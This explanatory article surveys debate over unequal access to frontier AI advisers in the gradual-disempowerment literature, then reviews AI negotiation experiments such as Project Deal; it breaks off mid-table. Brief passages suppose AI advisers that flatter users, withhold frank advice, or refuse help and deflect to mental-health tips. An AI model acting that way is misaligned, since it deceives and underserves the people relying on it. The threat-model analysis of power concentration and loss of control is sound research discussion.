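# Unequal access to frontier AI advice between elites, firms, states and ordinary citizens

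## What the worry is and the terms it uses

Unequal access to AI advice is the difference in which AI systems people and organisations can consult when they decide what to do. It has become a point of dispute in work on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) is the fullest statement of that idea. Most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk dealt with people who misuse an AI system, or with a system that escapes its makers' control. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

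The argument starts from two reasons institutions serve people. The first is deliberate control, which people exercise by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. The second is need. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need staff and customers who earn wages. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed near 60% of national output for over a century and consumer spending is around 70% of it, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that need may do more than voting to make institutions serve people, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's five co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview.

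AI reduces the need for human work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, but a system that can do almost any mental work leaves them less to do. This can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that has people check every decision loses business to one that doesn't, a ministry saves money when it automates, and each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. Institutions may also fail to correct one another. Firms that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and looser rules then let them profit more. "The drift" refers to this process while it is under way. It could leave people living comfortably but with no influence over important decisions or, in a worse outcome, unable to afford land, energy or food.

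All of this is reasoning about incentives, and people's confidence in it varies enormously. Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, expresses great uncertainty about how likely the various scenarios are.

### A state that lives on AI profits

The mechanism is clearest in public finance. Most governments now rely heavily on taxes on what their citizens earn and buy. This gives them a selfish reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. Government revenue depends on those people, and tax collection works only because most of them pay without much coercion.

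Then AI takes over more of the work. Wages shrink as a share of income and the profits of whoever owns the AI systems grow. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε is an elasticity that governs how much labour income there is to tax. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the most a government can raise by taxing labour falls from about 46% of output when capital takes 40% of income to under 10% when capital takes 90%. In the latter case, the government has to tax AI profits or go without the lost revenue.

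Once a state taxes AI instead of wages, its incentives toward its citizens change. Schools no longer earn back their cost in later tax receipts, and strikes stop very little. Money now flows from the state to citizens, who depend on it for a living. Kulveit and colleagues emphasize this reversal because redistribution, the usual remedy for lost wages, restores household incomes but also gives the state leverage over households. If AI also replaces police officers and soldiers, the government need not worry that they will refuse an order. Elections can continue, but the government risks less by ignoring them.

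Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their own people, are a partial precedent. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. Irwin and colleagues name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and write that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The more useful lesson from those two is that a state can keep its citizens fairly comfortable while giving them little say. Norway fits the analogy less well. It grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, but it had built that democracy before the oil arrived and never stopped taxing its people.

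### The hope and the objection

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and answer "not necessarily", since pressure on one institution spills over into others that might have resisted. Other writers are more hopeful because they think AI itself could help. An AI adviser is a system that tells a person or organisation how to pursue its interests. If it also acts for them, for example in a negotiation, it is an AI representative. An aligned adviser serves its user's interests and tells the user the truth as far as it can. If such advisers existed, a voter could ask what a proposed reform would do to her influence in twenty years, and a shareholder could ask whether a new company structure leaves anyone able to overrule the AI systems. Both would get honest and competent answers, and they could vote, sue or sell accordingly.

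Writers disagree about whether AI advisers would help even if everyone had the same one. Forethought, a research organisation, imagines forecasting and scenario planning on demand, and names gradual disempowerment among the failures that such tools could help people avoid. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that aligned AI might handle hard problems so much better that refusing to hand over decisions would be the real mistake. Even Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that advocate for people among their possible remedies, though they doubt that aligning individual systems is enough.

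The objection from unequal access is that the best advisers may go to the people and organisations that gain from the drift, while the public gets weaker ones, or gets them later or with restrictions. Forethought expects access to the best AI systems and computing power to be unequal, and thinks this favours abuse. In a footnote, it raises the possibility that elites keep a clear picture of the world for themselves and leave everyone else with a distorted one, though it does not know how likely that is. Duvenaud told Wiblin that governments are unlikely to let citizens have AI capable of organising an effective protest, and will keep the most capable models for themselves. A price list or a security rule could also produce the gap without anyone intending harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts who gets help from very advanced AI among the things that early work could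 change.

### What counts as strategic advice

Most requests to AI today are for help with a fixed task. Strategic advice covers what to aim for and how to achieve it in competition with others who are also planning.

Suppose a union official at an insurance company that is automating its claims department asks an AI system to summarise the redundancy terms in a long contract. This is task help, and whether the summary is correct doesn't depend on what software the company's lawyers use. She then asks whether the union should accept the severance offer now or hold out, which of the company's deadlines are real, and what management will do if the members vote no. The value of these answers depends partly on the other side, because management can ask its own adviser the corresponding questions about the union. If that adviser is better at guessing her next move than hers is at guessing management's,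 she may lose ground, even though her adviser would have served her well against an unaided opponent.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the term "super-strategy" for the extreme case, in which AI systems play adversaries off against one another, find loopholes, simulate thousands of plans and predict how the other players will behave. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can bargain and bid directly against other people's agents, so the side with the weaker agent can get a worse deal. With older technologies such as the personal computer, a neighbour's faster machine did one no harm.

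### Who is being compared

The access gap is the difference between the best AI one group can use and the best another can use. Seven groups matter when judging this gap, and they overlap. For example, an engineer at an AI company may also be rich.

Staff of AI companies get access to a new model first. The release lag is how long a given group of outsiders then waits for access. Governments may come next. An American executive order of 2026 gives the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before public release, according to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. Some large firms also get early access as preview partners. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had opened its Sol model to trusted partners and selected organisations before the wider release, and that Anthropic still limited its Mythos model to a small number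 of trusted organisations.

Wealthy individuals can buy more AI, including the use of many agents at once. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which several limited agents working in parallel did better than one stronger agent, though the returns fall off when the agents are too alike. In July, more than 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users were paying subscribers, or roughly one in eighteen, and the rest were free users. The last group is people in countries without access, either because no provider serves them or because a government blocks it. In June, US export controls took Anthropic's Fable model offline around the world for nearly three weeks. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects access to frontier AI to become scarce and selective, contrary to the common view that market pressure will soon make it abundant.

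Several of these groups could gain from the drift, at least for a while:

- AI companies sell the substitute for human labour, so every job that moves to a machine is potential revenue, and staff who hold shares profit with them. The companies also have a reason to resist rules that would slow the process.
- Governments could gain income that does not depend on their citizens' work, and officials and soldiers who never object. Politicians who use AI advisers to win elections gain sooner than that, as 80,000 Hours points out.
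- Large firms that automate early can undercut slower rivals. They may also hold private data that makes their agents better, which attracts more customers and yields more data.
- Wealthy individuals live more on capital than on wages, so a shift of income from labour to capital favours them.

Subscribers and free users get cheaper and better services, perhaps for a long time, but they lose bargaining power as workers and citizens. People in countries without access may be worst off, because the chips and the companies are in a few rich countries. Irwin and colleagues worry that those countries will decide how to tax AI and that other countries will fall behind.

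The winners may not keep their advantage for long. Duvenaud compares them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think that a great deal of power could end up with AI systems instead of a small human elite. If they are right, a well-advised billionaire has some reason to want this shift stopped, but also has reasons to wait.

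### Models, tokens and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The term is loose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats it as meaning little more than particularly capable general-purpose AI. When comparing groups, the term has to include models that the developer has not released, because otherwise the comparison would miss the advantage of the staff who already use them.

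A token is a word or part of a word, and providers measure and price the use of a model in tokens. The number of tokens in the same sentence varies between models and between languages, as Irwin and colleagues note. Two people charged the same price per token may therefore pay different amounts for the same answer because one asked in English and the other in Burmese.

Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to answer, as opposed to the power its developer used to train it. Using more of it can produce a better answer from the same model, typically because the model works through more intermediate steps. Two customers of the same model may therefore get advice of different quality. Sharp and colleagues add that harder tasks use more tokens and that stronger models usually cost more per token, which pushes providers towards premium tiers.

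Safeguards are the refusals, filters and rerouting that stop a released model from answering some requests. A filter might block a question about breaking into a computer network, or the provider might pass the question to a weaker model. Under vetted access, only approved organisations may use a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards. A particular customer can therefore lack access to a capability that exists and is even on sale.

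Open weights are the main alternative to renting a model from its developer. The weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that publishing them lets other people reuse, modify and adapt the model. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot later raise the price of a downloaded copy or switch it off. However, Sharp and colleagues observe that once the weights are free, computing power and engineering skill become the scarce inputs, and well-resourced users have more of both. Users who rent a model avoid the expense of running it themselves but depend on the provider's terms.

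## Breaking the argument into claims that can be tested

The worry about unequal access combines several claims, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject others. Written out separately, they are:

- A good AI adviser would notice the drift and tell its user.
- When two sides compete, the one with the better adviser tends to win.
- The people and organisations with the best advisers gain from the drift.
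- Because they gain, they will not act on their advisers' warnings or share them.
- The public's advisers are too weak to make up for this.

The claim that an AI adviser could detect the drift matters as much to the hope as to the objection. If no adviser could detect it, nobody would get a warning, and it would matter much less who had the best model. The weakest step is the assumption that people who gain from the drift will keep quiet about it, because someone can profit from a process this year and still want to stop it before it harms her.

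Most of the argument over these claims took place in 2025, in blog posts and the comments under them. The main participants were Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher; Tom Davidson, who wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*; and Jan Kulveit, who is first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*. Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on his main post and Davidson a couple of days on his, so the probabilities they give are informed guesses.

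### Noticing and winning

Suppose a government proposes to cut its taxes on wages and replace them with a levy on AI profits. A voter asks her AI adviser what this would do to her influence. A weak model might tell her only that her take-home pay will rise. A stronger one might add that ministers will have less reason to care whether people like her have jobs. Her adviser needs a certain absolute level of skill to notice this, but once it does, its answer stays correct even if the finance ministry has a far better adviser.

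She then joins a campaign against the bill, and the ministry asks its own adviser how to get the bill passed. That adviser may work out which of the campaign's supporters would settle for a small concession, which ministers can offer them a week before the vote. As in the union official's dispute, the outcome now depends on the advisers' relative skill. She could still lose with an adviser ten times better than last year's, because the ministry's has improved more.

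Unequal access should therefore weaken the public's ability to notice the drift less than its ability to respond. The two abilities need different tests. To test noticing, researchers could remove the names and dates from accounts of real institutional changes and check whether a model identifies the changes after which people lost influence. To test whether a response would win, they have to set two advisers against each other, as bargaining experiments do.

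This distinction works best for changes that happen in public. Anyone's adviser can read a tax bill, but outsiders can't read a company's internal rules about which decisions its AI systems may take without a human, and the company can use its own adviser to draft disclosures that reveal little. An outsider's adviser then has to work out what a better adviser has left out, so noticing a change also depends on who has the better adviser.

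An adviser might also see the drift and say nothing useful about it. Kulveit imagines asking a polite and lawful AI whether one is losing power. It says yes, and that only a massive reform of government would prevent this. But it says it cannot help with anything that might destabilise the government, and offers some mental health advice instead. Davidson, trying to build the best case against his own view, describes a market in which people prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, and developers stop selling frank advice on subjects that make the developers look bad. Duvenaud expects people to keep using the systems even after hearing about such biases, much as they use Wikipedia, because most don't know an expert they could ask.

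Davidson doubts that the market would go this far. AI systems have to be truthful wherever customers can check, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. A company's employees also have strong reasons to want the truth. He adds that developers could use truthful models internally. That would protect the developers but create a different kind of access gap, in which people inside the company get honest advice while those outside get flattery. A comparison of test scores could miss this gap, since the two versions might be equally capable.

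### Greenblatt: people with power will ask

"The intelligence curse" is another name for the economic part of the drift. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Greenblatt doubts that this would kill huge numbers of people or leave every human powerless, but finds it quite plausible that a small group would end up with much of the power. He thinks the problem would mostly go away if people had aligned AI representatives that helped them use the power they have now.

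Greenblatt says this depends on everyone's representative being competitive as well as aligned, and on people getting theirs before they lose their influence. The access objection is mainly a prediction that the public's representatives won't be competitive, rather than a challenge to his reasoning.

Greenblatt's argument is strongest for people who already hold formal power. Shareholders, board members and government officials want to know whether a change in how their organisation works would reduce their control. They can ask an AI system what a proposed arrangement would lead to, and choose a different one if it predicts that they will lose control. They could in principle put an AI in charge of a company and tell it to serve the company's mission instead of its owners, but he thinks they are too shrewd to do so. If a few organisations did it anyway, other people's advisers would notice,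 and the courts could step in.

Greenblatt thinks it plausible, or even likely, that some people will grab power by making AI systems loyal to themselves, deceiving the public and interfering with other people's access to advisers, so he doesn't assume that everyone will get the warning. He rejects only the idea that very powerful people wouldn't ask advisers until the organisations they run had already deceived them. His position therefore supports the claim about noticing and contradicts the claim that elites would ignore a warning, but it is much less reassuring for ordinary citizens.

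One critic in the same discussion thought consulting people at all would be too slow once AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds. Greenblatt answered that owners can let AI systems run a company and still ask whether they are losing control of it. The critic's other point is harder to answer. Leaders who hold back to keep control may lose their positions to leaders who don't, and after a few rounds the people in charge will be the ones who ignored the warning.

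Greenblatt's response rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, an idea from earlier work on AI safety. The assumption is that an aligned AI could increase its human owner's share of wealth and influence using any plan that an equally capable ruthless AI might use to increase its own. Each owner's share then stays roughly where it started without any need for cooperation, provided the owner saves instead of spending.

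The critic put the disagreement as a contest between two teams of humans and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same, but insists that its humans stay in charge. The critic predicts that A wins and that the humans in A have by then lost control of it. Greenblatt changed the set-up to two AI companies and gave B a random head start, anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead with equal likelihood. If alignment is solved, B's AI can do everything A's can and still defer to its humans about what to do with the winnings, so B has almost a 50% chance. If alignment is unsolved, B stops for a month to work on it and succeeds half the time. B now wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6, and only if the month's work succeeded:

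2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

This loss is a third of B's original chance. It is serious, but B suffers it once, whereas the critic expects it to recur with every new generation of AI.

Greenblatt did not apply this arithmetic to unequal access, but it carries over easily. Suppose that alignment is solved and that B gets each new model L months after A, where L is at most three. B's chance of winning is then (3 − L)/6. A two-month lag reduces it to 1/6, the same as when alignment is unsolved, and a three-month lag reduces it to zero. The lag hurts B because strategy-stealing requires an AI as capable as A's.

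All these figures assume that the winner takes everything, which Greenblatt questions. If the loser ends up with a somewhat smaller share instead, a two-month lag is a minor disadvantage. Judging how much unequal access matters therefore requires measuring both the size of the gap and how much the side that is behind loses from a gap of that size.

### Davidson: a few dozen leaders would save themselves

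Davidson accepts that the drift could deprive ordinary citizens of influence and leave power with capital owners, executives and officials. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues' further claim that these elites would lose control too.

Davidson thinks that dozens of people control the few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and the few AI companies that would matter most. If alignment is solved, each of those people can have a truthful and superhumanly capable assistant, which would tell them that their present course ends in disaster for them too. For that disaster to happen, they would have to compete ferociously with one another despite the warning, or accept an extreme change in culture, and Davidson cannot see why they would.

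The leaders' situation also favours cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's cheating later, and cooperation can become stable. Davidson thinks the leaders are probably in a repeated game, that AI could help them make and check agreements, and that governments can regulate companies. At worst, leaders could wait out the fiercest competition in a bunker and then take control of what their AI systems had gained.

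He guesses that extreme concentration of power is ten times as likely as all humans losing control even though alignment is solved.

Davidson's argument exposes an assumption in the access objection, that people who act on a warning will also share it. In his account, a well-advised leader acts on the part of the warning that concerns himself. He keeps the power to overrule the AI systems that run his company, but he has no particular reason to ensure that his former employees keep any power over him. Giving the best advisers to a few people could therefore make the loss of all human control less likely and rule by a few more likely.

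Davidson then argues against himself, at some length. He imagines about twenty frontier AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt and sell AI products. The elite is now hundreds of people who don't trust one another, and several things keep them from acting together:

- They expect to live comfortably whatever happens, so the loss of long-run control doesn't frighten them much.
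- They have come to believe ideologies on which it isn't a loss at all.
- A binding agreement might require them to hand military power to an AI system, which they are reluctant to do.
- One country's AI can verify another's only by inspecting its training data and code, and the second country won't allow that before it has verified the inspector.

He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely, and he expects power to be more concentrated than it is in the story. His conclusion depends heavily on whether dozens or hundreds of people have to agree. That depends on how many companies stay at the frontier, which we can count.

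### Kulveit: a company's adviser against yours

Kulveit's *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (June 2025) responds to the proposal that everyone should have an AI representative. He thinks representatives would help a little, and would rather have them than not. As an illustration, he supposes that individual people hold about 60% of the world's agency, the capacity to pursue goals and achieve them, while companies and states hold 20% each. If every person then gets an AI representative, it would be strange if companies and states didn't get them too, since they build and buy AI. And if they do, every citizen may be guaranteed some minimum quality, but whoever spends more on computing power will have a far stronger representative.

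Suppose people start with 60 units of capability, and companies and states with 20 each. If AI doubles what each person can achieve and multiplies what companies and states can achieve by six, all three groups end up with 120 units. Everyone has become more capable, but people's share of the total has fallen from 60% to a third.

Large companies have always had better lawyers, but Kulveit argues that both sides currently think with human brains. In many disputes a company can do no better than the best person working on the case, and an outsider can sometimes outsmart that person. He doesn't expect this to last when the contest is between "my o5-mini-cheap" and "corporate o8-maxed-inference". In this invented example, the individual's model is older, smaller and has little inference compute, so a policy that removed one of these disadvantages would leave the others. Kulveit admits that the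 result isn't certain, because nobody has a good theory of how differences in reasoning power affect what each side can get. His group started bargaining experiments on the question but cut them back almost to nothing for lack of money.

His other argument is that companies stand to gain more from AI than individuals do, even if everyone uses the same model. A company has to spread its thinking across many people, who lose information, delay decisions and pursue different goals. AI systems built to work together can share plans and information freely, so they would improve on this arrangement more than on a single person's brain, which already runs that person quite well. Individuals' AI representatives have different goals because their users do, so getting a million of them to agree on a strike or a boycott is still a collective action problem.

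A commenter on Kulveit's post replied that representatives whose users share values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies would not be alone in having this advantage. That seems right for groups such as unions, whose members already want roughly the same thing. Such coordination helps less where the public is divided, and people may well be divided about the drift, because it brings many of them cheaper services for years.

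Better advice also can't replace resources a person lacks. Greenblatt's representatives help people use the power they already have, and critics asked what one could do for a manual worker who owns nothing and is outperformed by robots. Others pointed out that large fortunes tend to earn higher returns than small ones, so the rich might pull ahead even if everyone had equally intelligent advisers. The law can also stop people from acting on good advice. A reply to Davidson noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time.

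Timing is also a problem. While models are weak enough for the user's own skill to matter, a company's legal department will get more out of them than a tired worker with no interest in politics. By the time the user's skill no longer matters, the models are good enough to replace the worker, who has already lost his bargaining power. One objection is that powerful people compete with each other for office and for votes in legislatures, and some of them would gain by defending public access to AI. This may be the best reason to think that the public could get by with second-rate advisers, since a voter with one well-advised faction on her side doesn't have to outwit the other faction by herself.

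### Leaders who serve their institutions

Davidson's argument requires that the people at the top are in control. Kulveit doubts this. In a comment on Davidson's post, he wrote that states and large companies aren't controlled by a few dozen people, and that the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant. A chief executive gets status, money and some room for her own preferences, and in exchange she does what keeps the company growing, mostly without noticing the bargain. Kulveit expects institutions to align their AI systems to institutional interests. If they do, the chief executive's excellent AI adviser may serve the company, and look after her only as far as the company needs her.

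His example is the British crown. The government still collects taxes in the King's name, through an agency descended from the customs collectors of the thirteenth century. Medieval kings had a large say in setting those taxes and could spend the money, but Charles III has little role in either.

Kulveit sees two possibilities for a government's AI systems. If they serve the state in general, human officials end up approving decisions they don't make. If they serve particular people, such as the president, they would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which many people inside and outside the government would fight.

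Davidson responded by asking why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the AI systems' goals while they still could. He added that an AI that truly served the state's formal goals should protect the state's people. Another commenter objected to the royal example, arguing that English kings did not lose power through gradual drift. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II, who also defied it, was replaced by a successor who accepted limits on his power. Later monarchs, knowing what had happened to those two, gave up the rest of their power peacefully.

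The commenter is right about the history, and it weakens Davidson's argument as well as Kulveit's. Charles I knew that Parliament was taking his power, resisted, and lost the war. Greenblatt and Davidson predict that leaders will notice they are gradually losing power and resist, but those leaders may still lose to a better-organised opponent. In this case the opponent would have to be an institution that has come to run on AI, and the opposing sides are less clear than they were in the 1640s.

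Cases in which an institution's growth conflicted with its leader's personal power could help test how far leaders serve their institutions. Founders who refuse to give up voting control of their companies, even when investors would pay more for the shares if they did, suggest that some leaders protect their own interests effectively. Career managers without large shareholdings fit Kulveit's description better.

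### What each outcome requires

The argument that a few people will rule rests on different claims from the argument that everyone will be disempowered. In the first outcome, some people still decide what happens and everyone else has lost the means to influence them. In the second, no person or group is in control, even if some humans are very rich.

| Claim | Does rule by a few need it? | Does the disempowerment of everyone need it? |
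|---|---|---|
| A good adviser would notice the drift | Yes, at the top: leaders have to see a threat to themselves in order to escape it | No. This outcome is more likely if no adviser notices |
| The better adviser tends to win | Largely, though wealth or force could have the same effect | No |
| Those with the best advisers gain from the drift | Yes, and they have to keep their gains | Only for long enough to delay them |
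| They will not act on warnings or share them | They keep the warning to themselves and act on it for their own benefit | They fail to act even for their own benefit |
| The public's advisers are too weak | Yes | Not necessarily: strong advisers fail too if cooperation costs too much |

The access objection is therefore mainly an argument for expecting rule by a few. Anyone who fears that all humans will lose control must explain why well-advised leaders would fail to save themselves. Unequal access doesn't explain this, but Kulveit's account of leaders as servants would, as would a failure to cooperate.

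Duvenaud's fear is of this last kind. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), an essay that largely endorses the idea, Greenblatt wondered whether he disagreed with Duvenaud and his coauthors because they expected some people not to get an aligned representative, or because they expected disempowerment even if everyone got one. Duvenaud confirmed that it was the second, though he was not certain of that view. He said the matter would be settled for him by whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

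His example is an arms race between neighbouring local governments, each with its own superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement that human negotiators had missed. They might also race to be the first to make irrevocable threats. Governments with less sophisticated diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because they suspect a trap they cannot detect. In that last case, the gap between advisers prevents an agreement that could have left everyone better off, including the side with the best adviser. That side therefore has a selfish reason to want its opponents to have advisers they can trust.

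He also offers an analogy about monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely speak for them. Other people, companies and government departments care only about their own growth, and the representatives gradually become a small, poor constituency. Taxes and bids for the land keep rising until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. Their advisers are loyal and as intelligent as anyone in the city, but the monkeys contribute nothing the city's economy needs.

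Equal access would leave most of the problem in place if Duvenaud is right, but would come close to fully solving it if Greenblatt is right. The benefit of narrowing the gap therefore depends on which of them is right about cooperation, and data on prices and release dates can't settle that.

### The climate comparison

Under all of these positions, even Duvenaud's, people might get an accurate warning. Some participants doubted that a warning would do much good, and one pointed to climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, has been telling governments for decades what their emissions will do, and governments rarely get forecasts this reliable. Coordinated action has still fallen short because political systems are slow, favor short-term interests and avoid unpopular measures. The same participant cited AI companies, whose leaders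 spoke openly about catastrophic risk but kept developing AI because, they said, a competitor would otherwise do it first.

The recipient was not persuaded. He understood the panel's reports to be less gloomy about the current course than the comparison implied, and he asked how the world could have become so prosperous if cooperation is that hard. Both sides have a point, because governments have acted on climate change, but late and not enough.

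The climate comparison is most relevant to the link between warning and action. Climate reports are free, so oil companies and schoolteachers can read the same ones. Action was still slow, so a public with excellent advisers might also be slow to act on the drift. This is stronger evidence against the hope that good advice would lead the public to act than for the objection from unequal access.

In some ways the drift looks easier to deal with than climate change. Almost every country and billions of people contribute to emissions, while Davidson's list of those who matter for AI is short. The 1987 treaty to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer worked, and only a small number of companies made those chemicals. Leaders also have more personal reason to act on the drift, since ignoring it may eventually lose them their own positions, while most of the harm from ignoring the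 climate falls on other people.

Another difference points the other way. A country that delays its climate policy by ten years has a warmer climate, but its citizens can still vote, strike and withhold taxes as effectively as before. Delaying a response to the drift weakens those means of response. A late and partial reaction, which is roughly what climate policy has been, might therefore do much less to counter the drift.

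Climate reports explain what is happening and which policies would help, but they leave out strategic advice, such as how to get a particular bill past a particular committee. A personal AI adviser could help a campaigner with that, so the slow response to climate change doesn't prove that well-advised citizens would do as badly. But the industries that opposed climate policy would have had advisers too, and could have paid for better ones.

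## Testing whether a better adviser gets better results

Most of the direct evidence on whether the side with the better AI wins comes from experiments on haggling over prices. Haggling is a narrow kind of contest, but it is easy to score, and researchers can change the AI on one side while keeping everything else the same. In most of these experiments, the AI makes the deal itself rather than advising a person who decides.

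### Project Deal

The experiment closest to a real market is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each of them $100 to spend. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to negotiate. Each person's answers became the instructions for an AI agent that traded for them. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging system. Nobody could step in or veto a deal. After the trading ended, people exchanged the actual goods, which included snowboards and ping-pong balls.

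Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know about this. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

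With only 69 people, Opus could easily have gone by chance to those with the most desirable belongings. Anthropic therefore compared each person with themselves, using a method called person fixed effects. Suppose an employee closes seven deals in the mixed market where Opus represents her and five in the one where Haiku does. Her belongings, minimum prices and instructions are the same in both, so they can't explain the difference of two. The estimate is essentially an average of such differences. It comes from the people whose model changed between the two mixed markets, because someone who had Haiku both times has no Opus result to compare.

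| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Likelihood that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 38% |

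By the usual 5% threshold, the first three results are significant and the last two are not. The average participant in the real market took part in about 5.4 deals, so two extra deals is a lot. The price differences are also large relative to the price of the goods, which had a median of $12 and a mean of about $20. A better agent was worth roughly an eighth of the mean price to either the buyer or the seller.

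One striking but atypical example is a broken folding bike, which the same seller sold to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but that gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model in the same-item comparison. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the goods sold.

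The price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose which items to pursue and whom to trade with. If Opus was better at spotting good opportunities, the price estimates overstate its skill at haggling. This distinction matters less to the person Opus represents, who benefits from either skill.

Opus users may also have gained partly at the expense of Haiku users. The real market, in which everyone had Opus, accounts for 186 of the 782 deals across all four markets, slightly less than a quarter. Unless the other all-Opus market was unusually busy, the presence of Haiku agents changed who got the deals without reducing the total amount of trade.

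### What the participants noticed

Anthropic reports that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence on prices. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. The average rating was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. But an average near 4 could come either from deals rated as fair or from a mix of deals rated as unfair in opposite directions.

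Participants also ranked the four markets by what they had ended up with in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the sample is very small. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer their Opus result to reach significance. If 60% of all people preferred the Opus result, a group of 28 would include 20 or more of them only about 15% of the time. The data therefore fit a modest preference for Opus as well as they fit no preference.

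Still, 11 people preferred the result from the weaker model, and they could see all four outcomes when they answered. A customer in a real market sees only one outcome and never learns what a better agent would have got, so a disadvantage should be harder to notice there than it was in this office.

The setting was also unusually friendly. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent to come across as nice, not as a haggler. No large firm with its own interests took part. Both models came from Anthropic, which earns more when customers choose the more expensive one. The experiment resembles Kulveit's contest between a cheap model and a company's best, but with much lower stakes and a smaller difference in resources.

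Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea under tighter control. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading. Their agents then traded the books. Each person had also ranked ten books, which gave the researchers an independent record of their preferences. Agents correctly identified which of two books a participant would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short of the best possible allocation mainly because agents didn't know enough about people's preferences, and much less because they traded badly.

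The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so the results are less likely to be due to chance than those from a single week of trading. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. However, a stronger model can't fully make up for missing information about what its user wants. Someone who spends an hour explaining her aims to a cheap model might do better than someone who spends five minutes with an expensive one, though neither experiment tested this.

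### Simulated buyers and sellers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues had tested the same question earlier, without human participants, in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025). They collected the retail prices of 100 real products (electronic devices, vehicles and homes) and had a model estimate each one's wholesale cost. A buyer agent and a seller agent then haggled for up to 30 rounds. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the budget. Nine models played both roles against one another and against themselves, using 50 of the products and five budgets.

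To put a price on being outmatched, Zhu and colleagues started from negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the test, played both sides. They then replaced one side with a weaker model and compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed:

| Weaker model | As buyer, against DeepSeek-R1 | As seller, against DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | pays about 2.1% more | receives 14.1% less |
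| Qwen2.5-7B | pays about 2.1% more | receives 7.6% less |
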